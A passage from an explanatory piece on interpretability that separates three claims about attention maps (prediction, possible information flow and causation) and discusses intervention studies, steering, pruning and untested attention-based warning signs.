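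That comparison shows that a text can receive more attention and have less effect. Santana and Vico also conclude that high attention isn't necessary for an effect, but their data can't support this because every message received at least a quarter of the attention. They measured only the last layer that uses ordinary attention, and they averaged over its heads. Of the model's 32 layers, 24 use linear attention, which doesn't produce a table of softmax weights. The message may have influenced the model mainly through those layers, or through a few heads whose attention is hidden by the average.

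### Three claims about an attention map

Much of the dispute comes from treating three different claims as one: that an attention map predicts an outcome, that it shows where information could flow, and that it shows what caused the output.

Attention maps can predict whether an answer is correct if they differ in some regular way between correct and incorrect answers, which researchers can test on new examples. The work on hallucinations and Java code supports this for particular models and tasks. The maps could differ because of the error, or because difficult questions affect both the attention and the answer.

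Attention maps show where information could flow because a head copies nothing from a position to which it gives a weight of exactly zero. A weight above zero allows copying, but it doesn't show how much the head copies or which word the information came from. Even if one head gives a word a low weight, the model may still use that word, because an earlier head may already have moved its information to another position.

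Showing that attention caused an output requires changing the attention weights and checking whether the output changes. Jain and Wallace did this and found that the output often didn't change. Their result counts against the claim that attention to the particular highlighted words caused the output, and Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply doesn't re-establish that claim. Their reply does show that trained attention carries information about important words, which is closer to the claim about prediction.

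If a before-and-after comparison is only meant to establish whether heads read from the same positions as before, it needs the second claim, and the two maps are direct evidence of whether they do. The objection that Jain and Wallace invented their weights doesn't apply here, because the modified model computes its own weights and the same intervention acts on every input. Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversaries were similar in this respect, and they kept the original predictions while attending differently. A modified model's attention map can therefore change without its behaviour changing.

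The claim that an intervention harmed or helped a model by changing its attention is causal. The two maps can't establish it, and neither can a correlation between the size of the change in attention and the loss in accuracy. Establishing it takes an experiment such as freezing attention. Similar maps don't rule out a change in behaviour, as the robot model with STAR showed.

A change in attention could also serve as a warning sign, even if researchers can't explain its cause. This use depends only on the first claim, but researchers would have to test it on modified models. A classifier trained on an unmodified model learns how attention differs between easy and difficult inputs. Steering or pruning can shift the same numbers for other reasons, for example by weakening the sink in every head, and the classifier might then report errors everywhere or miss real ones. An untested warning sign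 can fail badly. Among the pruned versions of GPT-2 small, the attention averages looked most normal in one that usually preferred the wrong name.
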